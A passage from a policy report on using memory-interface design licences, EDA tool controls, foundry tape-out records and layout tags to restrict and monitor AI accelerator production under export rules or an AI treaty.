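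A limit on total bandwidth separates phones from accelerators better. A threshold of 500 GB/s is more than seven times the phone's bandwidth and still covers the accelerator. But any threshold that covers the accelerator also covers the RTX 5090 graphics card, which has more than three times the accelerator's bandwidth. Some laptops would need a licence too. Apple's M4 Max, a laptop processor with LPDDR5X, has 546 GB/s, the same as the accelerator in the example.

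This overlap matters less for designs than it would for finished products. Nvidia sells many gaming cards, but one generation of its desktop graphics processors contains only about five designs, and an authority would have to review each only once. Nvidia also designs its own interfaces, so a rule on licensed designs would mostly affect its smaller competitors.

A single processor that serves both markets is harder to deal with. Nvidia also sells the RTX 5090's processor in a workstation card that has 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the gaming card, and can therefore run much larger AI models. Memory capacity would distinguish the two cards better than bandwidth does, but the manufacturer sets the capacity when it mounts the memory chips, months after tape-out. A supplier of interface designs could not know it in advance.

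Designers can also stay just below a threshold. Nvidia's RTX 5090 D V2, a version of the RTX 5090 for China, has 384 data pins and 1,344 GB/s of bandwidth, so a limit of 1,400 GB/s would cover the standard RTX 5090 but not the China version. An accelerator company could split its 546 GB/s design into two chips of 273 GB/s each. The chips would need a fast link between them, but each would fall below the 500 GB/s threshold.

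### Customer and process node

A customer list restricts companies regardless of which chips they design, so a rule that names Huawei covers both its phone processors and its accelerators. A new, unlisted company can freely license a PHY for an accelerator. An American list would also not cover Qualcomm's AI200, because Qualcomm is an American company. This exemption suits a control aimed at China, but it would be a serious omission in a treaty meant to count every country's accelerators.

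The company that signs the licence may be working for someone else. VeriSilicon, for example, designs chips for clients and licenses some of the circuits, so a supplier that checked only VeriSilicon's name would not know whose chip it was helping to build. Kharon, a risk research firm, notes that VeriSilicon's 2020 prospectus named Huawei, ZTE and the camera maker Dahua among its customers, and that the company has disclosed little about its customers since. A list of restricted companies also takes time to update. Richardson and Aarne, in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, estimate that a shell company takes days to set up and can take years to shut down. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, says the United States was on track in 2026 to add fewer names to the Entity List than in any year of the past decade.

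A PHY layout works in only one process, so process node is an objective test. But all three products use advanced processes, and flagship phone processors usually move to a new node before most accelerators. A rule for 16/14 nm and below would cover nearly every modern phone. A rule for 3 nm and below would cover flagship phones and miss an accelerator made at 5 or 7 nm. An accelerator designer could also put its PHYs on a separate die in an older process.

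| Definition | Phone chip | Gaming card | LPDDR5X accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM designs only | Not covered | Not covered | Missed |
| HBM, GDDR7 and LPDDR5X designs | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chips above 500 GB/s | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chips above 1,400 GB/s | Not covered | Covered | Missed |
| Listed customers | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer | Missed if the designer is unlisted |
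| 16/14 nm and below | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless the PHYs are on an older die |
| 3 nm and below | Flagships covered | Not covered | Missed at 5 or 7 nm |

A workable rule would probably combine several of these tests. It could cover all HBM designs, but cover GDDR7 and LPDDR5X designs only when the finished package exceeds about 300 GB/s. Four LPDDR5X interfaces, enough for most laptops, provide 273 GB/s, which is below that limit. To exempt gaming cards and the fastest laptops, the rule could borrow the phrase "designed or marketed for use in a data center" from the October 2023 US chip controls, as quoted by CSIS. But a company can change its marketing without changing the chip, as the workstation card shows.

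### The replication problem

Any rule based on total bandwidth has to account for designers using a licensed block more than once. The phone processor contains one copy of a 64-pin LPDDR5X PHY, and the accelerator contains eight. By the earlier estimate of chip edge, the largest single die has room for sixteen, which would provide 1,092 GB/s. The supplier sends the same file in every case, and each copy delivers 68 GB/s, so a limit on the PHY's own speed cannot distinguish the phone processor from the accelerator.

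One remedy is to write the limit into the licence. The contract would name a single chip, the number of copies of the design the customer may place on it and the total bandwidth of the package. Suppliers already tie many licences to one project, so this would mostly add limits to an existing clause. They might also notice a breach, because their engineers often review where the customer has placed the PHYs and how it supplies them with power. A customer that intended to cheat could skip the review, at a higher risk that its first chip fails.

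The other remedy is a check at tape-out, when the foundry receives the complete layout. Layout files normally store a repeated block once, with a list of its positions, so software can count the copies. If the supplier sends the PHY layout directly to the foundry, the foundry inserts each copy itself and so knows how many there are. A designer with the full layout could disguise the copies by merging them into the surrounding circuits, but could not remove the contacts that connect each interface to the package, so an inspector could count those instead. Counting contacts would also work for a PHY the designer built in-house.

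The check has to extend to packaging. Suppose a designer makes a small die with two LPDDR5X interfaces that together provide 136 GB/s, and places four of them around a processor that has no memory interface. Each die looks harmless at tape-out, but the package has 546 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Only the packaging company, or an authority with records from both factories, would know the total.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a comparable measure for enforcing an AI agreement, in which inspectors visit factories to verify that they make only authorised chip designs. An authorisation could state the maximum number of memory interfaces. A phone processor with one interface would pass an automatic count, so inspectors could spend their time on other designs. The United States could press TSMC and Samsung to run the same check without a treaty, but SMIC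 would have no reason to cooperate.

### Why HBM designs are the easiest to define

HBM designs largely avoid these problems because almost no consumer product uses HBM. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes HBM joined to an AI processor by advanced packaging as the basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips. It cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. A phone or console maker would have little reason to pay for HBM. The main legitimate users outside AI are makers of scientific computers, network equipment and some programmable chips, and they have few enough projects that an authority could review each one.

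The number of copies on a chip also matters much less for HBM PHYs. A single HBM3E PHY connects to a memory stack at 1,229 GB/s, as much bandwidth as eighteen LPDDR5X interfaces, so one copy is enough to identify a chip with unusually fast memory. An authority could require a licence for the first copy without counting the others.

A definition based on pin count would miss the planned SPHBM4 variant. A safer definition would name the family of JEDEC standards and also cover custom stacks that connect through a general die-to-die link. HBM interface designs are the easiest to define, but a new rule on them would add the least because governments already restrict the HBM chips themselves.

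### Why denying designs alone leaves a way around

A company that cannot license a PHY can still design one if it has EDA tools. Its engineers need them to simulate the analog circuits, draw the layout, calculate the unwanted effects of the wiring and check the result against the foundry's rules. Denying the company these tools as well makes the PHY harder to design and hinders the design of the rest of the chip.

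The effect would depend on the process node. Kleinhans's *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* (2022), partly funded by the US State Department, found that only Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sold software for the whole design process, which has more than 40 steps. Kleinhans thought it highly unlikely that a Chinese company would match them this decade, but expected Chinese alternatives for particular steps and kinds of chip much sooner. Chinese tools are strongest in steps such as analog design at older nodes. Richardson and Aarne report that Empyrean, the leading Chinese EDA company, already sold a complete set of tools for 28 nm.

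A Chinese team that lost access to all American tools could therefore still try to build its PHY on a separate 28 nm die. University groups have made very fast individual circuits in that process, although a complete PHY is much harder to make. A PHY on the same 7 nm die as the processor would be more difficult to design without American tools, even if Empyrean's claim to support that node is true for some of the design steps.

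An authority can also use EDA controls after a customer has received a PHY. The customer can keep using the PHY layout, but the main EDA tools need current licence keys, so withdrawing the tools can slow the project if the team hasn't finished laying out the chip.

One drawback of an EDA control is that it reaches far more companies than a control on memory interfaces. CSIS reports that China had 3,243 chip design companies in 2022, most of which had nothing to do with accelerators. By contrast, the rough earlier estimate of 1,250 interface licences a year worldwide covers every kind of interface, and it still equals only about 3% of the 40,507 export licence applications that BIS reviewed in 2022.

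US rules can cover a PHY made in China or South Korea largely because its designers used American software. If Innosilicon lost access to that software and learned to lay out its PHYs with Chinese tools, the United States would also lose its main legal basis for controlling them.

### Where foundry rules already cover the chip

For some chips, a control on designs and EDA tools would duplicate the existing foundry rules. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled accelerator. The November 2026 rule removed the transistor-count exceptions for Chinese designers, so a Chinese company now generally needs BIS approval to have such a chip made abroad without a licence. If BIS refuses approval, the company cannot easily manufacture the accelerator at TSMC or Samsung, so denying it a PHY as well would change little.

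The combined control would add reach over chips that unlisted Chinese companies plan to make on SMIC's 7 nm process, where no foreign foundry checks the customer. American suppliers already need a licence to provide a PHY for that process, but foreign suppliers often do not, and an EDA supplier may not know which foundry its customer will use. Requiring a licence for both PHYs and EDA tools, whatever the foundry, would remove that uncertainty. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect Chinese factories to be capable of printing millions of high-end processor dies in 2026, which would make this group of chips the most important one.

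A separate PHY die could also fall outside the foundry rules, because the presumption does not apply to older processes with planar transistors. A Chinese designer could have its processor made at SMIC and order a 28 nm die with the memory interfaces from a foreign foundry. If a supplier had a fast enough PHY design for that process, a control on interface designs might be the only measure that applied to the order.

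| Chip | What foundry rules do | What a control on designs adds | What an EDA control adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese accelerator made abroad at 16/14 nm or below | Designer generally needs BIS approval | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Chinese accelerator made at SMIC at 7 nm | Little, because no foreign foundry is involved | Foreign PHY suppliers, if the rule covers them | Slows in-house PHYs and the rest of the chip |
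| Chinese 28 nm PHY die made abroad | Usually nothing | The most reach | Less, because Chinese tools exist |
| Accelerator designed by a US or close ally's company | Exempt or easily approved | Reach only under a treaty | Reach only under a treaty |

### Suppliers in other countries and foreign engineers

A US rule on American designs would send customers to Taiwanese, South Korean and Malaysian suppliers unless those countries adopted it too. Countries usually agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which the United States used in 2022 to control design software for gate-all-around transistors together with 41 other countries. Taiwan and Malaysia are not members, so they would have to adopt the rule separately, or the United States would have to extend its own rule to designs made with American tools.

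A newer approach is to reward countries that adopt similar controls by exempting exports to them. BIS did this in September 2024 when it restricted technology for gate-all-around transistors, and Britain, Japan and some European countries had introduced comparable rules by early 2025, according to CSIS. A similar exemption for memory interfaces could let suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea trade freely with American customers if their governments required licences for exports to China. Governments would also need to agree on the threshold, since a supplier in a country with a looser limit would win the customers that others refused.

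The control would also affect suppliers' own staff. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. CSIS counts 1,347 approved licences of this kind in 2022, of which 473 (35%) involved 3E002, the existing entry for processor design. A new entry for memory interfaces could require Synopsys and Cadence to seek licences for Chinese engineers who already work on their PHYs. The rule on gate-all-around transistors included an exemption for foreign nationals from certain countries, and a rule on interfaces would probably need a similar one for existing staff. Without one, the rule might push experienced PHY engineers towards the Chinese companies it was meant to hold back.

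### Existing licences, updates and the delay before a control works

A new control cannot recall the designs and software that customers already have. CSIS reports that before US sanctions began, Huawei acquired many ten-year EDA licences that support designs down to 7 nm. If Huawei bought them shortly before the US added it to the Entity List in 2019, they would expire around 2029.

The effect of losing EDA updates depends on the foundry. Richardson and Aarne estimate from accounts by four Chinese writers that foundries revise their process design kits about once a month on average. A foundry generally supports only the latest version, so a designer with old software soon has trouble checking a chip for TSMC. But SMIC can keep supporting an old tool if an important customer depends on it. A PHY layout needs revision less often, mainly when the foundry changes its process or the customer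 wants faster memory.

Companies can also prepare for a control on designs at little cost by licensing early. At the assumed average of $2 million per licence, PHYs for five combinations of memory and process would cost about $10 million, far less than stockpiling HBM for a large accelerator business. If an authority announced its rule months in advance, companies would probably rush to buy licences, which is a reason to make the rule effective at once or apply the tape-out check to old licences too.

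Even without a rush, a year or more passes between the start of a design and the first shipments. Suppose a project takes 22 months: a year from licence to tape-out, four months to get its first chips, and six months to test them and begin volume production. If a control began in January 2027, a project licensed just before it would ship in late 2028. A company refused a licence that January would need two to three years to build its own PHY, then ten months to make and test the accelerator, so it would ship between late 2029 and late 2030, a delay of one to two years. A company that found a Chinese supplier with a finished PHY for its process might lose only a few months.

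### The dispute over whether design controls pay

The case for tighter controls rests on concentrated supply and customers' need for continuing help. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China* presents one version, a 2021 letter in which Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to require a licence for every Chinese user of American EDA software. Their main example was Phytium, an ostensibly civilian company that had used such software to design processors for a Chinese military centre that tests hypersonic weapons. The centre had been on the Entity List for more than two decades, but the Commerce Department added Phytium only after the *Washington Post* reported the connection.

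McCaul and Cotton concluded that controls on named companies do not work in China, because the state can have any company it funds take over a listed company's work. They therefore wanted a country-wide rule, a matching Wassenaar control and a licence requirement for foundries making Chinese designs at 14 nm or below. The United States briefly adopted something close to the country-wide rule in 2025, and the foundry rules now resemble the licence requirement they wanted. McGuire (2025) made a similar argument to Congress about chipmaking equipment, saying that measures against individual companies could not keep pace with China's expansion.

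Kleinhans' account of the EDA market explains why such a control could last. Research is so expensive that small companies struggle to compete, engineers resist learning new software, and foundries prefer to support only a few toolmakers. In June 2025, Synopsys' head of investor relations called EDA one of two significant chokepoints in the chip supply chain, alongside manufacturing equipment. Interface designs are also closely tied to foundries, but changing supplier is easier because a chip on a new process needs a new PHY anyway.

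CSIS makes the opposing case in its report on design software and IP, arguing that controls push China to replace American suppliers, either by switching to other sources ("designing out") or by developing technology that avoids the American product ("designing around"). Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, Onto Innovation, which makes inspection equipment, and SEMI ESDA, a trade group for the design software and IP industry, funded the report. All three have a commercial interest in looser controls. CSIS concludes that workforce shortages and weak enforcement are more prevalent threats to the United States than the replacement of its design suppliers.

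The evidence in the CSIS report suggests a slower shift to Chinese EDA tools than the argument implies. Chinese companies' share of their home EDA market rose from 6.24% in 2018 to 11.5% in 2020, soon after Huawei's listing, but only to 12.5% in 2022. TrendForce estimated that China's self-sufficiency in EDA was just above 10% in 2024. Chinese companies spend about $270 million a year on EDA research, compared with $4.6 billion worldwide. The argument is much stronger for interface designs, because Innosilicon and Joinsilicon already sell modern PHYs, and a customer refused a design could switch to one of them for its next chip.

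Supporters reply that China would try to replace American suppliers anyway. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable US controls, and he argues that selling it advanced technology would only speed up its efforts. He was discussing AI chips and the machines that make them. His argument is weaker for a PHY that a Chinese supplier can already deliver, because selling an American one may take business away from that supplier. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) recommends controls that delay China while keeping it dependent on American technology for as long as possible. It is hard to do both with interface designs, since each refusal gives the customer a reason to try a Chinese PHY.

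The two sides also disagree about the economic effects of controls. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* argues that lost sales reduce the research that keeps American companies ahead, and the legal scholar Steinfeld (2025) warns that controls hamper the United States in chip design, one of its strongest fields. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) rejects the argument about research funding because demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so American companies can sell elsewhere any chips they do not sell to China. That reasoning does not apply to design files, because a supplier can license the same file to any number of customers, and losing a Chinese licence does not give it more to sell elsewhere.

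A control limited to memory interfaces would put little revenue at risk, however. China provided about 16% of Synopsys' revenue in its 2024 financial year, and Design IP made up about a quarter of the company's revenue in the three months to July 2025. If Chinese customers bought design IP in the same proportion as everyone else, those sales would make up about 4% of Synopsys' revenue, and memory interfaces would be only part of that. A country-wide EDA control would put far more revenue at risk.

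The past effect of EDA controls is also hard to measure. Richardson and Aarne argue that analysts credited them with damage that other restrictions had caused. When the United States listed Huawei in 2019, for example, the company lost access to design software, American chips and, later, TSMC. They find that controls on physical equipment and foundries had clearer effects, and that software controls were more likely to inconvenience Chinese designers than to stop them. They propose delivering EDA through the cloud with better checks on customers, but warn that a determined buyer could still use false documents and intermediaries.

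The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* goes further and proposes keeping all EDA software in a US-based cloud, where the government could cut off access and examine Chinese designs. Customers would have an obvious reason to avoid such a service. Suppliers that send a PHY layout only to the foundry already get part of the same benefit, since each new chip requires their cooperation. The supplier has to trust the foundry, so this arrangement would help most at TSMC and Samsung and least at SMIC.

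## Using licence and tape-out records to find undeclared chip projects

An AI treaty could let most companies license memory interfaces and require suppliers to report each licence. Inspectors would then compare the reports with the accelerator projects members had declared. Suppliers and foundries already collect much of this information, mainly to bill customers and catch mistakes before a chip goes into production.

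### What a supplier knows, and when

A supplier of memory interfaces usually learns of a chip project about two years before the chip goes on sale. It needs the customer's name for the contract and export checks, and the memory type, foundry and process node to choose the right PHY layout. The customer also has to give a planned tape-out date so that the files arrive in time. Most customers describe the product too, but the supplier can't easily check this.

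Suppliers keep such records. Design & Reuse reports that Silicon Creations, which licenses clock and interface circuits, has counted 1,000 production tape-outs on FinFET processes. The company also knows that customers are using its newest 2 nm designs in AI, mobile, data-centre and blockchain chips.

On the 22-month schedule used earlier for an accelerator with a licensed PHY, the information would arrive in this order:

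| Event | Months before volume production | What the supplier or foundry learns |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry and evaluation | More than 22 | Memory type and process node |
| Licence and delivery | 22 | Customer, stated product, planned tape-out date |
| Review of the chip's layout | 22 to 10 | Number of copies of the PHY and their position |
| Tape-out | 10 | The complete layout (foundry only) |
| First chips | 6 | Whether the interface works |
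| Royalty reports | After sales begin | Number of chips sold |

Licensing enquiries would give the earliest warning, because companies evaluate a design before they license it. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard* repeats Rambus's warning to investors that its licensing cycle is long and costly. But many enquiries never lead to chips, so reporting them would add a lot of work for inspectors.

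Royalty reports come too late to serve as a warning, but they include the number of chips, which a licence does not. If a company had declared 10,000 accelerators and paid royalties on 14,000, inspectors would ask about the other 4,000. Many licences produce no such reports. Under some of Rambus' agreements, the customer stops owing royalties after a time. At Arteris, which licenses the networks that connect blocks inside a chip, royalties made up 11% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 ($2.5 million of $22.9 million) (Arteris 2026).

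### Identification tags in chip layouts

A foundry receives a chip's layout as a file, traditionally in a format called GDSII, which stores the shapes to print on each layer. The file can also hold text, and suppliers add a few lines, called a tag, to identify a licensed block. The tag has no effect on the finished chip.

The VSI Alliance (VSIA), an industry group for design IP, wrote the standard for these tags. TSMC (2001) announced that it was the first foundry to use the standard. TSMC's software read the tags during mask preparation, warned customers who had used an outdated version of a block, and produced royalty reports. VSIA (2006) released the standard to the public with a free tag reader donated by the chipmaker Freescale.

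Tagging is harder for designs that suppliers deliver as code, such as memory controllers, because the customer's software mixes the code with the rest of the chip and nothing in the final layout identifies the supplier. Accellera's *Soft IP Tagging* (2013), a standard from another industry group, solves this with an empty cell of zero size. The supplier includes the cell in its code, gives it a name beginning "LEGALLY_REQUIRED_DO_NOT_REMOVE", and adds instructions that stop the design software from deleting it. The cell's layout contains the tag, so the tag reaches the final file.

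An Accellera tag must contain the supplier, product, version and date, and, once the design has a layout, the process and the block's area. It can also include an export control code (ECCN) for each country, because countries may classify the same product differently. Suppliers could add these codes easily. Synopsys, for example, already lists an ECCN for a small test circuit in its online catalogue. The tag does not name the customer or the chip's purpose, but the foundry knows who sent the file.

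The standard also requires tag-reading software to count every copy of a block, including copies inside other blocks. If a chip contains two copies of block A, and each contains two copies of a tagged PHY, the report must list four PHYs. For a chip with eight tagged LPDDR5X interfaces, an inspector could calculate the memory bandwidth of 546 GB/s from the report alone.

Foundries still use the tagging system. TSMC's *IP Alliance* explains that tags provide tracking records from customers' tape-outs, and TSMC posts a summary of production use to help other customers choose designs. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, quotes a TSMC manager as saying customers can see how many companies have adopted a design and how many tape-outs and products have used it. TSMC has also opened its tag format to suppliers outside its partner programme, according to SemiWiki. Intel's *IP Alliance* describes a similar system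 at Intel's foundry, and Intel requires its suppliers to comply with it. At these foundries, an inspectorate would mostly be asking for copies of existing records.

It is less clear whether Chinese foundries do the same. Rosenberg (2006), in *VSIA's SIP Reuse Standards*, describes an agreement signed in Beijing in August 2005 that licensed VSIA's standards as the basis for China's own. A common format would make records from both countries easier to combine, but a 2005 agreement is poor evidence of what SMIC scans today.

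### How easily a designer can remove a tag

Removing a text tag takes a few minutes. Accellera warns that its tagging system "is not secure" and is meant for honest users and suppliers. In a letter published in Aycinena's *Bill Martin* (2013), Martin, an engineer who had taken part in VSIA, pointed out that deleting a few lines of source code removes the tag completely. A designer with the full layout of a PHY can delete its text just as easily. Martin wanted foundries to scan every chip and report the results to suppliers, and he expected that the US government might one day require tamper-proof tags. The tagging group is now inactive, according to Accellera's *Intellectual Property (IP) Tagging Working Group*.

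Merging at the foundry, where the designer receives only an outline of the PHY, is much harder to avoid. In the engineering forum thread *gdsii stream out problem*, a designer posting as scscsc described this arrangement for a foundry's basic logic cells. The designer had to leave the references to the foundry's cells intact, or the foundry would take the cells for the designer's own circuits and not replace them. A designer who deleted the reference to a PHY would get a chip without a working memory interface. The foundry therefore has a record of the merge, as long as the supplier never gave the customer the full layout.

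Watermarks could help where the customer does have the full layout. *ICMarks* (2024) hides a supplier's signature in the positions of a block's logic cells. In tests on benchmark layouts, the signature did not lengthen the wiring or slow the circuit, and an attacker who knew the method could not remove it without seriously damaging the layout. A PHY supplier could mark the digital part of its hard macro this way, but not the analog circuits. To find the mark, inspectors would need the chip's layout and the supplier's help. The method would not help them identify a PHY that the accelerator's designer had built itself.

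### What inspectors could learn from a finished chip

Inspectors who find a complete accelerator can often identify its memory from the part numbers on the memory chips. If the processor has no memory attached yet, as in a shipment of bare dies, they need to examine the processor itself.

Semiconductor Insights' *Identifying IP cores* describes how a company that analyses chips identifies the IP cores in them. Engineers open the package, strip the metal layers from the die and photograph the transistors underneath. The image shows the chip's main blocks, including memories, clock generators and data transceivers. The process destroys the chip, so inspectors need a spare one.

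PHYs are fairly easy to find in an image of a chip because they lie along the edge of the die, and their width and contacts show which type of memory they connect to. An HBM3E PHY takes up nearly three times as much edge as an LPDDR5X PHY, and an HBM4 PHY has thousands of closely spaced contacts. Woo and colleagues describe a GDDR7 chip as needing 44 fast data wires, while an LPDDR5X interface has 64 data pins.

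Speed is harder to determine from an image. Eight LPDDR5X interfaces running at 6.4 Gb/s per pin would deliver 410 GB/s instead of 546 GB/s. Some PHYs also support two generations of memory. Inspectors would therefore have to assume the highest plausible speed or test a working chip.

An image can also help identify the PHY's supplier. Semiconductor Insights compares a hard macro's layout, layer by layer, with a design it has already analysed. This comparison is relatively cheap, and the PHY's supplier could provide the reference layout. Controllers are much harder to trace because each customer's software turns the code into a different arrangement of thousands of cells, and those cells could be anywhere in the chip's digital logic.

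Inspecting a finished chip gives at most about six months' warning of volume production, and only if inspectors obtain one of the first samples. Die inspection is more useful for confirming a suspicion or checking that a chip matches its declaration.

### Three undeclared accelerators

Suppose the United States, China and the other main chip-producing countries have joined a treaty, and three companies are secretly developing accelerators. Each chip has eight LPDDR5X interfaces, no HBM and a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which is high enough to fall under US chip controls.

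The first company licenses its PHY from Synopsys, telling it that the chip is a laptop processor, and has the chip made at TSMC. Synopsys has the contract, the delivery records and perhaps a layout review showing eight copies of the PHY. TSMC has the tape-out file and a record of the merge or the tags. If the customer is not on a US restricted list, there may be no government record, because most of these exports need no licence. An inspectorate could get the companies' records if the United States and Taiwan passed laws requiring the companies to hand them over. Apple's M4 Max is a real laptop processor with the same bandwidth, so the eight copies would not prove a violation. Inspectors would also have to look at the arithmetic units in the layout.

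The second company licenses its PHY from Innosilicon and has its chips made at SMIC, so Chinese companies hold the same kinds of record. If the company is hiding the project from the Chinese government too, the government could collect the records and pass them on. If the government is running the project, it could tell Innosilicon and SMIC to leave it out of their reports.

Inspectors could then check the supplier's accounts for missing licences, although this works better for small suppliers. At the assumed average of $2 million, one missing licence would equal about a third of the RMB 43.4 million that Joinsilicon earned from licences in 2025, but less than 0.5% of Synopsys' Design IP revenue in a single quarter. Inspectors could also interview staff, especially the supplier's support engineers, who often work on the customer's chip. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower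 programmes likely to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production.

The third company is a large maker of phone processors that designs its own PHY and has the accelerator made at the foundry it already uses, so no supplier of interface designs has a record of the project. If the company needs a new PHY, it will probably order a test chip. If developing a PHY takes two to three years, as estimated earlier, the first test chip would go to the foundry 22 to 34 months before volume production, at least as early as a licence would appear. But a test chip like this could also be for a phone. If the company already has a PHY for that process, it can put eight copies on the accelerator without a test chip, and the first outside record is the accelerator's tape-out.

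| PHY supplier | Who holds the records | Earliest useful record (months before volume production) | Could an inspectorate get them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | Synopsys and TSMC | Licence, 22 | Yes, with new laws in two places |
| Innosilicon | Innosilicon and SMIC | Licence, 22 | Only if the Chinese government cooperates |
| None (in-house) | The foundry | Tape-out, 10, or an ambiguous test chip, 22 to 34 | Yes, if the foundry's government cooperates |

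An inspectorate with full access to every foundry could find all three accelerators at tape-out without licence records. Licence records would give it about a year's more warning of the Synopsys customer's chip and, if China cooperated, of the Innosilicon customer's.

### Comparison with monitoring HBM, fabrication and packaging

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to work today. They consider secret factories for frontier AI chips infeasible because such plants are so large and complex. Their analysis covers AI accelerators but not consumer graphics processors.

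Monitoring HBM would miss all three accelerators in the scenario, and monitoring advanced packaging would probably miss them too. Monitoring logic fabrication would cover them, but inspectors would have to pick them out from a much larger number of phone, laptop and car chips.

Counting wafers would also be a weak check, because a violation could involve very few chips. Scher and colleagues propose banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the number of the scenario's accelerators that would match the limit is:

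16 × 15,800 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 53

A single wafer can hold about 60 dies of the largest printable size, so a company could break the rule with its first test wafers, before it ordered anything that looked like volume production. It would still need an interface design and a tape-out for those chips, so licence and tape-out records would be as useful for finding a small batch as a large one.

| What inspectors monitor | Covers GDDR7 and LPDDR5X accelerators | Approximate warning before volume production | False alarms from consumer chips | Trade secrets exposed |
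|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM output | No | A few months | Almost none | Sales by customer |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly not | Weeks | Few | Package designs and volumes |
| Wafers at logic factories | Yes, if inspectors can recognise them | Up to 4 months | Many | Production volumes |
| Tape-out records | Yes | 10 months | Few above a bandwidth limit | Chip layouts, unless software does the counting |
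| Interface licences | Only with a licensed PHY | 22 months | Many for LPDDR5X, few for GDDR7 and HBM | Future products |

The number of false alarms from licences seems manageable. If a quarter of the roughly 1,250 interface licences a year are for memory, inspectors would have about 310 to review. At two working days each, that is about 620 days of work a year, or three full-time staff. A bandwidth limit like the 300 GB/s suggested earlier would reduce the work.

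Exposure of trade secrets may be a bigger obstacle. A list of new licences would show a company's rivals and foreign governments which products it plans to sell in two years. Chip companies already share some of this information, but on restricted terms. When TSMC started its system in 2001, it produced detailed reports by chip and wafer only with the customer's approval. The summaries it now shows other customers contain counts of tape-outs and products.

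An inspectorate could limit the exposure of customer information with numbered licences. The supplier would report a licence number, the memory type, the process node and the maximum number of copies, but withhold the customer's name. The foundry would report the same licence number at tape-out, along with the number of copies it had counted. Inspectors would ask for the name only if the two reports did not match or the chip exceeded the bandwidth limit. This would protect honest companies fairly well, but it would not catch a supplier and a foundry that both left out the same chip.

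### What a treaty would have to add

The main treaty drafts track chips from the factory onwards, so they would need new rules to use these records:

- Suppliers in every member country would report each new licence for an HBM, GDDR7 or LPDDR5X interface. The duty would also apply to design-service companies.
- Companies that design their own PHYs would declare each one, with its process node, and each chip that uses it. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting simply by having enough engineers.
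- Foundries would count the memory interfaces on every advanced chip at tape-out, including test chips, and packaging companies would report the total in each package. Foundries would count contacts as well as tags.
- Suppliers would keep full PHY layouts from customers and let the foundry merge them. This would not help with layouts that customers already have, so suppliers would also need to report old licences.
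- Members would protect engineers who report an undeclared project, and let inspectors interview a supplier's support staff.

Members would also need to agree what to do about suppliers in countries that stayed out. If Malaysia did not join, for example, a customer could license a design from SkyeChip and no report would reach the inspectorate. The foundry would still see the chip, and could refuse to make one whose memory interface had neither a licence number nor an in-house declaration.
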